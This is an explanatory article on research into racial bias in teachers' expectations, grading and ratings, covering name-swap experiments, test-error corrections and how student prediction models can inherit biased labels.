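# Teacher expectations, racial bias and student attainment: the evidence, and what it means for models that predict student outcomes

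## What teacher expectations are, and four ways to measure bias in them

A teacher expectation is a teacher's forecast of what a student will achieve later, such as finishing high school, or starting college but leaving without a degree. Psychologists have studied these forecasts since the 1960s, and economists more recently. American teachers expect less schooling, on average, of Black students than of White students, and students whose teachers expect less schooling of them tend to complete less. Researchers can find out whether the lower forecasts reflect racial bias without settling whether they help cause the outcomes they predict, and vice versa. Both questions matter for student prediction models, the statistical models that schools and colleges use to estimate students' later outcomes, because the records behind those models often contain teachers' judgements.

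### Forecasts, ratings and outcomes

A teacher expectation is a forecast of how a student will do, while a teacher rating is a judgement of the student's current work, skill or behaviour, most familiarly a grade. The Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a federal survey that followed American tenth-graders for a decade, collected both. Seth Gershenson and Nicholas Papageorge analysed data on roughly 6,000 of its students in *The Power of Teacher Expectations* (Education Next, 2018). Each student's math and reading teachers forecast how far the student would go in school, which is an expectation, and reported whether the student was "attentive" or "passive" in class, which is a rating. Researchers can eventually check an expectation against what happened. To check a rating, they need another measure of the same work or behaviour, and people can always dispute whether that measure is any better.

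Achievement and attainment are also different outcomes. Achievement is what a student knows or can do now, usually measured by a test. Attainment is how far the student gets in education, such as graduating from high school or college. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Report on the Condition of Education 2025* (2026) uses the terms this way, with "achievement" for test results and "attainment" for the highest degree earned. A student can score well at sixteen and leave college without a degree at nineteen, so a teacher could in principle affect one and not the other.

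Much of the research on attainment looks at the four-year degree, partly because people who have one tend to earn more. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, among Americans aged 25 to 34 who worked full time all year, median earnings in 2022 were $66,600 for those with a bachelor's degree and $49,500 for those with a two-year associate's degree. The racial gap in attainment is also now widest at the bachelor's level. The center estimates that 45.3 percent of White Americans and 30.2 percent of Black Americans aged 25 to 29 had at least a bachelor's degree in 2024, a gap of 15.1 percentage points. (Both groups exclude Hispanic people.) These are survey estimates, and the Black figure has a standard error of 1.8 points, so small changes from year to year mean little. The gap in high school completion has almost closed, with 96.6 percent of the White group and 95.8 percent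 of the Black group having finished.

Part of the college gap between Black and White students opens after they enrol. Among full-time students who first entered a four-year institution in 2017 to take a bachelor's degree, 68.1 percent of White students and 45.4 percent of Black students graduated within six years, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. For students who entered in 1996, the rates were 58.1 and 38.9 percent, so both groups have improved, but the gap has grown from 19.2 to 22.7 points. The measure counts only degrees from the college a student first attended, so it treats students who transfer and graduate elsewhere as non-graduates.

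Newer figures use yet another definition of completion. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates* (2025) reports that 69.0 percent of White students and 44.0 percent of Black students who started in fall 2019 completed college within six years. The data come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, which counts certificates and associate's degrees as well as bachelor's degrees.

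### Did the teacher forecast the outcome or cause it?

In the 2002 survey, teachers expected 58 percent of White students and 37 percent of Black students to earn a four-year degree. Education Next reported that 49 percent and 29 percent did. Teachers' expectations were too high for both groups, but the 21-point gap in expectations was almost the same as the 20-point gap in degrees. We can't tell from these figures alone whether teachers accurately judged a gap that already existed or helped create it.

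Brookings' *Do teacher expectations matter?*, an essay by a member of a team that worked on the same survey, gives two possible explanations for any correlation between expectations and outcomes. Teachers may be good at predicting who will succeed, without their expectations affecting the outcome, or the expectations may change the outcome. Researchers call the second a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning an expectation that was wrong at the start but brings about the outcome it forecast.

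That could happen in several ways. A student may sense that a teacher expects little, and become discouraged or make less ambitious plans. A teacher who expects little may explain less, mark differently, advise against the harder course, or spend the time on other students. All of this can happen without the teacher stating the expectation, or even being aware of acting on it.

Comparing students with the same test scores, grades and family income doesn't establish that a teacher's higher forecast causes a student to do better, because teachers see things that datasets don't record. A teacher may know that one student rewrites every essay and that another is about to leave home. Such facts influence both the forecast and the outcome, so if students with higher forecasts still do better in this comparison, the reason may only be that the teacher knew more than the researcher.

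Both readings can be true, because a teacher can be right about most students and still raise or lower the attainment of some. To measure that effect, researchers need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to the student's prospects. Experimenters can create such differences by giving teachers false information about randomly chosen students. Outside experiments, researchers look for differences that arise by chance, such as when a student happens to get a teacher who is optimistic about everyone.

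A teacher's forecast can also be biased without influencing the student. Even a badly biased forecast does no damage if it never affects how the student is taught. An accurate forecast cannot be a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense, but a teacher who acts on it may still keep a student at the level that was already likely.

### Four yardsticks for bias

In this literature, bias means a systematic difference in teachers' judgements by race, seen across many students or many teachers rather than in one harsh mark. Researchers have measured that difference against four benchmarks, and a claim that teachers are biased is hard to assess without knowing which one it uses.

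The cleanest way to measure bias is to have teachers judge identical work. Researchers give teachers the same essay or the same description of a student, and attribute it at random to a Black student or a White one, usually by changing the name. Because the attribution is random, any average difference in marks beyond chance must come from the change of name. The weakness of these experiments is that the teacher has never met the student, has only one piece of work to go on, and faces no consequences for getting it wrong. In a classroom, teachers know much more about their students, which might reduce the effect of bias or give it more opportunities to influence their judgment.

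Other researchers study real classrooms and check whether teachers give equal ratings to those of their students who have equal scores on a blind-marked test, where the scorer does not know who the student is. This method measures the judgments teachers make in their actual work. However, ratings and tests may not measure the same thing. A mathematics grade can properly reflect homework and class participation, and students with equal test scores may differ in both. Tests are also noisy, so students with the same score may not have the same knowledge.

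A different approach is to ask two teachers about the same student and compare their forecasts. The student, school and date are the same, so differences in family background or school funding cannot explain why the forecasts differ. If teachers of a different race from the student tend to give different forecasts from teachers of the same race, then the teacher's race has something to do with the forecast. Gershenson and Papageorge point out in Education Next that when two teachers disagree about whether a student will finish college, at least one of them must be wrong. The comparison does not show which one. It also assumes that the student is much the same in both classrooms, which may not be true.

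The last measure compares forecasts with students' real chances. Forecasts are biased if they are systematically too high or too low for students of one race. This measure is the hardest to apply because researchers can observe whether a student graduates, but not what the student's chance of graduating was. They have to estimate that chance from the outcomes of many similar students, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how they define "similar".

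Self-fulfilling prophecies make this harder still. Suppose a student has a 50 percent chance of getting a degree, but the teacher puts it at 30 percent and neglects the student as a result, which lowers the chance to 40 percent. Comparing the forecast with the later results of students like this one would show an error of 10 percentage points instead of the original 20, because the forecast itself affected the results. Gershenson and Papageorge therefore compare forecasts with an estimate of what would have happened if the forecasts had had no effect.

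### One student, two teachers

Different measures of bias can produce very different results, as a hypothetical case shows. A Black student and a White student have the same two teachers, one White and one Black, and each student has a 50 percent chance of finishing a four-year degree. The White teacher puts the Black student's chance at 55 percent, and the Black teacher puts it at 65 percent. Both teachers put the White student's chance at 65 percent.

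| | Real chance | White teacher's forecast | Black teacher's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black student | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| White student | 50% | 65% | 65% |

The White teacher's forecast for the Black student is 10 points lower than the Black teacher's. Since the two teachers agree about the White student, the White teacher seems to be underrating the Black student. But compared with the Black student's real chance, the White teacher's forecast is 5 points too high and the Black teacher's is 15 points too high. By this measure, the Black teacher has the larger bias, in the student's favour.

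The conclusion changes again when we include the White student. The White teacher overestimates the White student's real chance by 15 points and the Black student's by only 5, while the Black teacher overestimates both by 15. So the White teacher is more accurate, but is also the only one who treats the students unequally. In the 2002 survey, too, less optimistic forecasts for Black students could be the more accurate ones.

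Finally, suppose that both teachers give an essay the same mark whatever name is at the top, and that both rate the two students, who have equal test scores, as equally skilled. Comparing marks for identical work, or ratings of students with equal scores, would then show no bias in either teacher. The White teacher still judges students' futures unevenly, perhaps because of beliefs about money or family support that never come up when marking an essay.

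### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

None of these measures can identify a teacher's motive. A prejudiced teacher thinks less of Black students out of hostility or contempt, and holds to that view whatever the evidence. Statistical discrimination is judging a person by the average of their group, and it requires no hostility. A teacher might know the degree rates from the 2002 survey, 49 percent for White students and 29 percent for Black students, and have seen work from two students that suggests a 60 percent chance for each. Because the teacher does not fully trust the work, it gets a weight of 70 percent and the group average gets 30 percent. The forecast for the White student is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 49, or about 57 percent. For the Black student it is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 29, or about 51 percent. The teacher bears no ill will and is right about the averages, but the Black student's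 forecast is six points lower because of how other people did. Better information about each student should shrink that difference, but it would do little to change a prejudiced teacher's view. Many real cases probably fall between the two. Brookings raises the possibility that well-meaning White teachers see the hardships some Black students face and overestimate how much those hardships will hold them back. These teachers would be sincere, but their belief about the group would be false.

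### What a student prediction model does

A student prediction model calculates the same kind of forecast that a teacher makes. For example, a hypothetical school district has 2,000 tenth-graders and enough counsellors to coach 200 of them through college applications. The district wants to coach students whose college prospects are uncertain, and it commissions a model to find them.

The developers begin with records of past tenth-graders. For each student, they collect the model's inputs, called features: grades, attendance, test scores, and a teacher's rating of effort from 1 to 5. They also collect the outcome the model will predict, called the label, which here is whether the student earned a four-year degree within six years of leaving high school. A computer then searches for the weights on the features that best reproduce the labels. The developers apply those weights to this year's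 tenth-graders to estimate each student's probability of earning a degree in that time. The district offers coaching to students between 30 and 60 percent, starting with those nearest the middle of that range.

The rule for allocating coaching places matters as much as how the probabilities are calculated. If a teacher underrates a student's effort and this lowers the student's probability from 35 percent to 25, the student falls outside the range and can't get a place. In a district that coached the students with the lowest probabilities, the same error would have given the student higher priority. If coaching works, the forecast has changed the student's outcome, just as a teacher's forecast can.

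No teacher directly decides this district's label, but it takes about eight years to become available. A district that wanted a label sooner might use one available by June, such as whether the teacher recommended the student for an advanced course. The model would then be predicting a teacher's judgement. If teachers had recommended Black students less often than equally prepared White students, the labels would contain a systematic error by race, known as label bias, and a model that fitted them well would repeat it. Deleting race from the features would not be enough to prevent this, because a student's neighbourhood or middle school can serve as a proxy, a feature that carries information about race.

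## Experiments in which teachers judge identical work by students of different races

In these experiments, researchers show teachers the same essay or math solution and use a name or photograph to attribute it at random to a Black or a White student. School records can't easily show whether teachers judge equally good work differently by race, because the students in those records handed in different work. The experimental design can be used to test any marker, including a language model.

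Random assignment also balances differences between the teachers. Suppose 1,000 teachers take part and 300 of them are harsh markers. About 150 of the harsh markers will get each version, and tired or inexperienced teachers will be divided about equally too, even if no one measures those traits. If 40 percent of the teachers who saw a White student's name pass the essay and only 30 percent of the others do, then either the name made the difference or the groups happened to be uneven. With 500 teachers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tries.

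If each teacher sees the essay under only one name, the experiment measures the average effect of the name, but not how any particular teacher would have graded the essay under the other name. A gap of five percentage points in the pass rate could arise because nearly all teachers have a slight bias that changes the decision only when they are undecided, or because one teacher in twenty fails the essay because of the name.

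### A brother called Dashawn or Connor

David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, ran an experiment with 1,549 American teachers, which he described in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* in Education Next. The teachers taught preschool through twelfth grade, and 69 percent were White. Each read a story about a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in the autumn of second grade. The story was 22 words long, according to The Hechinger Report, and Quinn's nephew wrote it out by hand with misspellings such as "FRIND". In one version the boy mentions his brother Dashawn, and in the other his brother Connor. Quinn took both names from a list of the most racially distinctive American names. He used the brother's name to signal the author's race because stating it outright might have made teachers suspicious.

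The teachers first rated the story on a seven-step scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade-level writing looks like. About 35 percent of those who read the Connor version put it at grade level or higher, compared with about 30 percent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. With about 775 teachers per version, a rough calculation gives a margin of error nearly as large as the gap, so the true gap for teachers like these could be anywhere from close to zero to nine points. Quinn got similar results, though, when analysing the ratings in other ways.

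The same teachers then moved to a new screen, with no way of going back, and rated the same story using a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. The rubric's four levels were that the writer fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts one with some detail, or gives a well-elaborated account. About 37 percent of teachers chose one of the top two levels whichever version they had read, so the racial gap had almost disappeared.

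To judge whether a story is at grade level, a teacher has to imagine a typical second-grader and decide how much spelling should count, and beliefs about race could affect both. With the rubric, teachers rate only how well the boy recounts an event, which they can check against the page. Quinn thinks specific criteria leave less room for stereotypes. This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric. Every teacher used it second, so a second look at the story may have helped. The rubric also had fewer rating levels, which Quinn acknowledges could have affected the result. A stronger test would give the rubric to a random half of the teachers and the vague scale to the rest.

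White teachers were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level than the Connor version, and women were 7 points less likely. Quinn found no significant gap among teachers of colour or among men. The largest gap, 13 points, appeared among teachers at schools where no racial group had a majority. Quinn calls these comparisons exploratory. The Hechinger Report explained that the experiment included too few White men and too few women of colour to show whether White women alone were responsible for the gaps. Because the story's author was always a boy, we don't know whether teachers would treat a Black girl's story the same way.

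Quinn also examined whether teachers' unconscious associations were linked to the grading gap, using an implicit association test. In this test, people press keys to sort faces and words, and a computer measures whether they respond faster when, for example, White faces share a key with words such as "intelligent". On average, the teachers associated competence more readily with White students than with Black students, by 0.41 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The grading gap was no larger among teachers with stronger associations, or among those who said they felt warmer towards White people.

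This doesn't rule out unconscious bias as the cause. Only 675 teachers produced valid scores, and researchers dispute how well the test measures any one person's attitudes. The teachers also took it after reading about Dashawn or Connor, which could have changed their scores. But this experiment doesn't support using such a test to find a school's unfair markers.

### Marking the answer and judging the student

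*Unconscious Bias in the Classroom* (Copur-Gencturk, Cimpian and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 390 math teachers in one southern state assessed 18 solutions by real middle school students. Some solutions were wrong, some partly right and some fully right. The researchers imitated the students' handwriting to add names such as Todd or Shanice. The teachers rated each solution's correctness on a ten-point scale, then estimated the student's mathematical ability on a seven-point scale.

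The names did not affect ratings of correctness, and they affected ratings of ability only when the solution was not fully correct. For partly correct work, teachers of colour gave higher ability ratings to students with White names than to students with Black or Hispanic names. White teachers showed a gender bias instead, rating boys as more able than girls when the answer was wrong. These findings are hard to reconcile with Quinn's result, in which White teachers produced the racial gap and teachers of colour showed none.

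Three members of the team repeated the experiment, using the same 18 solutions, with 458 elementary and middle school teachers from across the country (Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian, 2023, *Teachers' race and gender biases and the moderating effects of their beliefs*). They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They predicted that teachers would again rate correctness evenly, but would think boys and White students more able when the work was imperfect. The predictions about correctness and boys held, but the study found no racial bias in ability ratings on average. Teachers who were anxious about math tended to rate White students as more able, though the statistical support for this was marginal.

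The 2023 result weakens the 2020 finding on race but does not quite refute it. Teachers of colour, the group that produced the racial gap in 2020, made up about a third of the first sample (roughly 130 people) but less than a seventh of the second (roughly 60). For the second study, the researchers also asked teachers to judge ability in comparison with fifth-graders in general, so that nobody could apply a lower standard to one group. If vague standards allow bias, as Quinn's experiment suggests, this change may have removed some of it.

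A rubric with set criteria also produced nearly equal marks in an experiment on standards-based grading, in which teachers judge how fully work meets stated standards instead of adding up points. Reibel (2022), in *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance*, recruited 219 White educators online to mark the same essay, written by a real student in an advanced high school English course. Half believed the writer was called Jake and half believed he was called Jamal. The essay averaged 2.65 out of 4 under Jake's name and 2.60 under Jamal's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

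Educators using the same rubric were still influenced by other irrelevant information. Reibel gave some of them a favourable description of the student's earlier performance, some an unfavourable one, and some only the name. The essay averaged 2.93 with the favourable description and 2.43 with the unfavourable one. This half-point difference was ten times the difference between Jake's and Jamal's scores, and it was about as large for Jake as for Jamal. So if earlier reports on Black students were biased, a teacher who had read them could pass the bias on even while using a rubric and ignoring race.

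Some European evidence suggests that judgements about a student's future are also open to bias. According to Nothegger's essay *Equal grades, unequal chances* (2026), Hungarian teachers who read identical student profiles made different recommendations depending on the student's perceived ethnic background. The essay is mainly about children from immigrant families, whom teachers in several European countries help sort into academic or vocational schools. Nothegger adds that research on the role of ethnicity in these recommendations is more mixed than research on social class.

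Racial gaps have generally appeared when teachers had to go beyond the work itself to judge a student's ability, grade level or next school, but mostly not when they checked the work against definite criteria. The 2023 experiment is a clear exception, because it found no average racial gap in ability ratings either.

Another experiment may help explain why teachers' judgements of ability are more exposed to bias than their marking. In *An Exploratory Experiment Investigating Teachers' Attributional Race and Gender Bias*, Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian (2024) showed 413 math teachers a set of solutions that contained no racial or gender gap. They then told each teacher, at random, that one group had outperformed another, and asked why. Among teachers told of a racial gap, explanations included social conditions, effort, the test itself and biological influences on intelligence. A teacher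 who believes the biological explanation could mark every answer fairly and still expect less of a Black student.

### What teachers write to students

In 2026, Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian reported an experiment on teachers' written feedback. They asked 963 American teachers to comment on students' math work. The work stayed the same, but the researchers varied the race and gender of the student in the photograph beside it. They also randomly assigned teachers either to give specific feedback as usual or to emphasise high standards and make clear that the student had the potential to meet them. Psychologists call the second approach "wise feedback", and earlier experiments had found that it can help students when researchers write it carefully.

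The education blogger Pedro (2026), in *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?*, reported how often certain kinds of comment appeared in each group:

| Content of the feedback | Usual instructions | Told to convey high expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Both a strength and something to improve | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Positive comment on math ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Negative comment on math ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
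| Negative comment on effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction made the feedback more balanced, but it also led teachers to talk more about the student as a person. Most of the new remarks about ability were positive, though negative ones, which had been very rare, increased by a larger proportion. The teachers did not get better at analysing whether the solution was right, and their suggestions were no more tailored to the student.

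Some of the changes depended on the photograph. The instruction led to more negative comments about the ability of girls, both Black and White. Negative comments about effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. That exception alone doesn't show that teachers favoured White boys, because when comments are this rare, the increase for one group can be statistically significant while an almost equal increase for another narrowly misses significance. Showing favouritism would require comparing the increases directly. Evaristo (2026), in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, an account from the University of Southern California, describes the differences by race and gender as small. The experiment examined only what teachers wrote, so it can't show whether their comments would have discouraged any student.

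*Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, analysed comments by 541 teachers who saw randomly assigned photographs of students. It reports that most teachers wrote as though ability can grow and few treated it as fixed, though this varied slightly with the student's race and gender.

Teachers can also comment more kindly on Black students' work than on White students'. In an experiment reported in *Same Idea, Shifting Standards* (Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues, 2026), teachers expected a math problem to be harder for a typical student when they had a Black or Latino class in mind than when they had a White one. Yet there were signs that they gave Black students more positive and substantive praise for the same solution. Copur-Gencturk and colleagues summarise some earlier research that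 found low-performing Black and Hispanic students get more uncritical praise than White students at the same level.

A teacher might praise a Black student warmly because the work exceeded a low expectation, or for fear of seeming prejudiced, so warm praise is poor evidence that the teacher thinks highly of the student. Researchers who measure only comments to students could find a bias in favour of Black students even if the same teachers privately expect less of them.

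### How large is the average gap?

In a 2007 meta-analysis, Harriet Tenenbaum and Martin Ruck averaged the results of earlier studies, expressing each gap in standard deviations so that studies using different scales could be compared. Teachers had more favourable expectations of White students than of Black students, by 0.25 standard deviations, and than of Latino students, by 0.46. They had the highest expectations of Asian American students, by 0.17 over White students. If expectations follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.25 means that the average White student gets a more favourable expectation than about 60 percent of Black students do, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

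These averages include studies in which teachers didn't judge identical work, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between students. The studies are also at least nineteen years old. Quinn's experiment suggests a smaller effect. Its gap of 4.7 points corresponds to about 0.13 of a standard deviation, if we assume that teachers' opinions follow a bell curve with "at grade level" as a cut-off. That is roughly half the average that Tenenbaum and Ruck found for Black students.

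Experiments that found no bias may have missed a small one. Reibel found a difference of 0.05 points between Jake and Jamal, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The true difference could be zero, or it could be as large as Quinn's or the average in the meta-analysis. Reibel's experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large racial bias in marking with that rubric, but weak evidence against a small one.

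A small average bias could still matter to students near a cut-off. In Quinn's experiment, the bias changed the verdict on the same story for about one teacher in twenty. If a school used such verdicts to choose students for an advanced class, some students would lose a place because of the bias. Errors may accumulate over the years if a student's later teachers repeat them rather than correct them, but a one-off experiment can't measure that.

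### Objections to the experiments

Names can suggest social class as well as race. A teacher who reads "Dashawn" may assume that the student is poor as well as Black, and may mark down the story because of the assumed poverty. Dashawn is harmed whether the bias is about race or class, but the remedy and the other students affected would differ. If the bias is about class, a Black student called James might not be marked down, while a White student whose name suggests poverty might be.

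Names can suggest social class as well as race, but researchers can reduce this problem by testing names in advance. Before their 2023 experiment, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues asked 139 teachers what race, gender and social class they associated with each of 60 names, and the teachers mostly identified the intended race and gender. Photographs can replace names, but they introduce differences in clothes, expression and attractiveness. The best solution would be to vary race and the parents' occupations independently, so that some teachers read about a Black lawyer's son and others about a White cleaner's son.

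A subtle clue creates the opposite problem, because some teachers will miss it. If only 60 percent of Quinn's teachers noticed the brother's name and inferred race from it, they would account for the whole 4.7-point gap, and the gap among them would be nearly 8 points. The experiment would then understate how much perceived race matters.

Teachers may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Most people don't want to appear racist, so a teacher who guesses will probably mark the Black student generously. That would hide bias, so it casts more doubt on the experiments that found no gap than on those that found one. Quinn lowered the risk by showing each teacher a single story and leaving the questions about race until the end. In the math experiments, each teacher saw 18 solutions under a variety of names, which makes the purpose easier to spot. Copur-Gencturk and colleagues told these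 teachers they were helping to choose questions for a new test. Even so, the researchers later suggested that White teachers in the 2020 experiment might have seen through this explanation and disguised their bias. They couldn't confirm this because they hadn't asked those teachers what they suspected.

The results for subgroups deserve much less confidence than the averages. Quinn found a racial gap among White teachers, the 2020 math experiment found one among teachers of colour, and the 2023 experiment found a possible one among teachers who were anxious about math. Writing and math may bring out different biases, but small groups also produce erratic results. Quinn's sample had about 480 teachers of colour, which gives a margin of error of around 8 points on the gap between Dashawn and Connor, so Quinn could have missed a moderate bias in that group. Researchers who test many subgroups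 will also find some gaps by chance. Even with no bias anywhere, ten independent comparisons would have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold.

The result can also depend on which piece of work teachers judge. Quinn used a single 22-word story and accepts that something peculiar to the story or the rubric may have affected the result. Reibel's essay came from an advanced course, so the educators may have assumed that Jamal was a strong student before they read it. Experiments that use many pieces of work, as Copur-Gencturk and colleagues did, depend less on the peculiarities of any one piece.

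The hardest objection to answer is that the students in these experiments are invented. Quinn says it is unknown whether the results carry over to classrooms, and suggests that they may apply better to anonymous essay marking, where the text can still reveal the writer's background. Outside an experiment, a teacher sees dozens of pieces of a student's work, which should reduce any bias that comes from statistical discrimination. But the teacher may also have clashed with the student or heard colleagues' opinions, and is often marking in a hurry. Educators in Reibel's study changed their marks after reading a brief description of earlier performance, so knowing more about a student doesn't always make the marking fairer. To find out whether bias is smaller or larger in classrooms, researchers have to study teachers marking their own students' work.

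## Comparing teachers' ratings with blind-marked tests

Many school systems record both teachers' ratings of their own students' skills and the students' scores on blind-marked tests, so researchers have compared the two for millions of ratings. Early studies mostly found that teachers rated Black students lower than White classmates with equal scores. Economists have since shown that an unreliable test can produce this pattern even when teachers are fair. After correcting for this, they still find lower ratings for Black students in Brazil, but slightly higher ones in North Carolina.

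### How the comparison works

Researchers fit a regression, an equation that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. In its simplest form it is:

rating = classroom intercept + b × Black + c × test score + error

"Black" equals 1 for a Black student and 0 for a White one, so b is the average difference in ratings between Black and White classmates with equal scores. If b is negative, teachers rate the Black students lower. In practice, researchers model the relationship between test scores and ratings as a curve instead of a straight line, and add terms for other racial groups and for traits such as gender.

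The classroom intercept gives each class its own starting level, which accounts for how generous or strict the teacher is. Without it, if Black students happened to have stricter teachers, the strictness would look like racial bias. But including the intercept also means the regression can't detect a bias that affects whole classes, such as teachers in mostly Black schools rating everyone too low.

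Much of the evidence comes from North Carolina, where students in grades three to eight took machine-scored multiple-choice tests in math and reading at the end of each year. Between 2007 and 2013, the state also asked teachers to rate each student's mastery of the subject on a four-level scale before they knew the test results. The top two levels counted as proficient. The state used the ratings to help set the test's cut-off scores, and the ratings had no consequences for the student or the teacher.

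Rangel and Shi, in *First Impressions Matter*, analysed about 203,000 of these ratings by 2,196 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers who were in their second to fourth year of teaching. White students' ratings averaged 3.06 and Black students' 2.60, a gap of 0.457 points. The gap was 0.416 among classmates and 0.059 among classmates with equal test scores. After adjusting for gender and age as well, it was 0.060 points, or 0.07 of a standard deviation. Teachers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to rate a Black student proficient than a White classmate with the same score.

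*"Model Minorities" in the Classroom* (Shi and Zhu, 2023) used the same state's records to study Asian students, this time with teachers of all levels of experience. It counted a student as over-rated if the teacher chose a higher level than the test score indicated. Teachers over-rated about 35 percent of students overall. They were 4.3 percentage points more likely to over-rate an Asian student than a White classmate with the same score and a similar record of absences and discipline, and about 2 points less likely to over-rate a Black or Hispanic student.

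Among Asian students, the advantage was 6.1 points for those whose families spoke a South Asian language at home and 2.4 points for those whose families spoke a Southeast Asian language. More than half of the Asian students had English as their home language, so these figures cover only part of the group.

Studies in England and Brazil also found lower ratings for Black students. In England, *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities* (Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves, 2013) found that teachers assessed Black Caribbean and Black African students significantly lower than White students with the same scores, according to Zhu's *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement* (2024). In Brazil, *Racial Discrimination in Grading* (Botelho, Madeira and Rangel, 2015) found a gap in the same direction. Its most conservative estimate was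 only about 0.02 of a standard deviation, according to Rangel and Shi.

### Why an unreliable test makes fair teachers look biased

A student's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions come up, whether guesses are right, and how well the student slept. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. When a test isn't perfectly reliable and two groups differ in average skill, students from one group will, on average, be more skilled than students from the other group with the same score.

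Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group, and the groups' true averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, with the White average 0.4 above the midpoint and the Black average 0.4 below it. Among students who score exactly at the midpoint, which is zero, the White students have scored below their group's average, some because they had a bad day, and the Black students have scored above theirs, some because they had a good day.

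With a reliability of 0.8, a student's true skill is on average 80 percent as far from the group's average as the score is. The White students who scored zero therefore have an average true skill of 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.08. For the Black students who scored zero, it is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4, or −0.08. A teacher who rates true skill perfectly and ignores race will rate the White students 0.16 higher. The regression will show a gap of 0.16 standard deviations at equal scores, which a researcher could easily mistake for bias.

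The same thing happens at every score. The false gap is (1 − reliability) × the difference in true averages, here (1 − 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.16. It would be 0.08 with a reliability of 0.9, and zero with a perfectly reliable test.

A teacher who practised statistical discrimination could produce the same result. If the teacher knew only a student's score and race, and made the best possible guess at the student's skill, the guesses would also differ by 0.16 at equal scores. The regression therefore can't distinguish a teacher who knows every student perfectly from one who knows little and relies on group averages.

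A reliability of 0.8 is realistic. Zhu reports that the typical error on North Carolina's 2010 tests was 0.455 of the standard deviation of scores in math and 0.353 in reading. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation due to error, which implies a reliability of about 0.79 in math and 0.88 in reading. Zhu then simulated 100,000 students whose teachers rated them purely on skill, with test errors as large as those in math. The usual regression made the teachers look 5.7 percentage points less likely to rate a Black student proficient. Adding classroom intercepts, which this simulation left out, changed the size of the false gap but not its direction.

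A rough calculation from Rangel and Shi's figures shows that test error could account for the whole average gap they found after adjusting for test scores. The adjustment removed 0.357 points of the 0.416-point gap between classmates, leaving 0.059. If the test had a reliability of 0.8 among classmates of the same race, the adjustment captured only 80 percent of the contribution of skill. The full contribution would be 0.357 ÷ 0.8, or 0.446 points, which would put Black students' ratings about 0.03 points above those of equally skilled classmates. The gap would reverse at any reliability below about 0.86. Rangel and Shi did not correct for test error, so their average gap is weak evidence that new teachers underrate Black students' skill.

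### Correcting for test error

The usual correction, which economists call instrumental variables, needs another test of the same students. Suppose that last year's test was as reliable as this year's and that students' relative skills haven't changed. The researcher uses last year's score and race to predict this year's score. Among students who scored zero last year, the White students average 0.08 this year and the Black students −0.08, because last year's luck doesn't carry over. If a teacher judges skill perfectly, her ratings of these students also average 0.08 and −0.08. The ratings match the predicted scores, so the estimated racial gap is zero, as it should be.

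This method works only if luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, and if the other test score is related to the teacher's rating only through the student's current skill. Neither condition is certain to hold. A student who is ill in test week may do badly in both subjects, and a teacher's rating may be influenced by remembering how weak the student was in September.

Zhu therefore tried five tests as the second measure. Two were in the same subject, from one and two years earlier, and three were in the other subject, from the same year and one and two years earlier. The data covered about 2.4 million ratings in each subject. Before correction, teachers were 0.4 percentage points less likely to rate Black students proficient in math than White classmates with equal scores, and 2.0 points less likely in reading. After correction, they were 1.8 to 2.7 points more likely to rate Black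 students proficient in math, and 0.6 to 3.2 points more likely in reading.

The gap favoured Black students with all five tests. It still did when Zhu used scores from the following year, which teachers could not have seen, and when Zhu left out students whose teacher had also taught them in the year or subject of the second test. The size of the reading gap is much less certain. It was below 1 point when the correction used earlier reading tests but about 3 points when it used math tests.

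Test error doesn't explain the higher ratings of Asian students. Because Asian students had higher average scores than White students, an unreliable test should have made teachers seem to favour them, and correcting for the error should have reduced the gap in over-rating. But in the regression Shi and Zhu used for this check, similar corrections increased the gap from 3.8 points to about 6. They reported corrected estimates only for Asian students, so their finding that teachers were less likely to over-rate Black students is open to the same doubt as Rangel and Shi's.

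Zhu reports that when Botelho and colleagues corrected for test error in Brazil, using the previous year's scores in the same subject, the gap halved but teachers still rated Black students lower. Burgess and Greaves did not correct for test error in England, so we don't know how much of the gap they found would remain.

### Higher grades for minority students in Germany

In *Discrimination in Grading*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) compared school grades with anonymously marked tests for 92,937 students in German and 81,022 in math. The students were in grades four and nine and took the tests between 2008 and 2018. About a quarter were ethnic minority students, defined as those who came from another country or had at least one parent who did. This category is different from race. The largest minority group had Turkish origins.

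Even without correcting for test error, teachers gave minority students slightly higher grades than classmates with equal scores and similar family backgrounds, by 0.03 standard deviations in German and 0.05 in math. The correction raised the gap in German to 0.10. The researchers did not correct the math gap because skill in German probably affects math grades directly, which would make the German test an unsuitable second measure.

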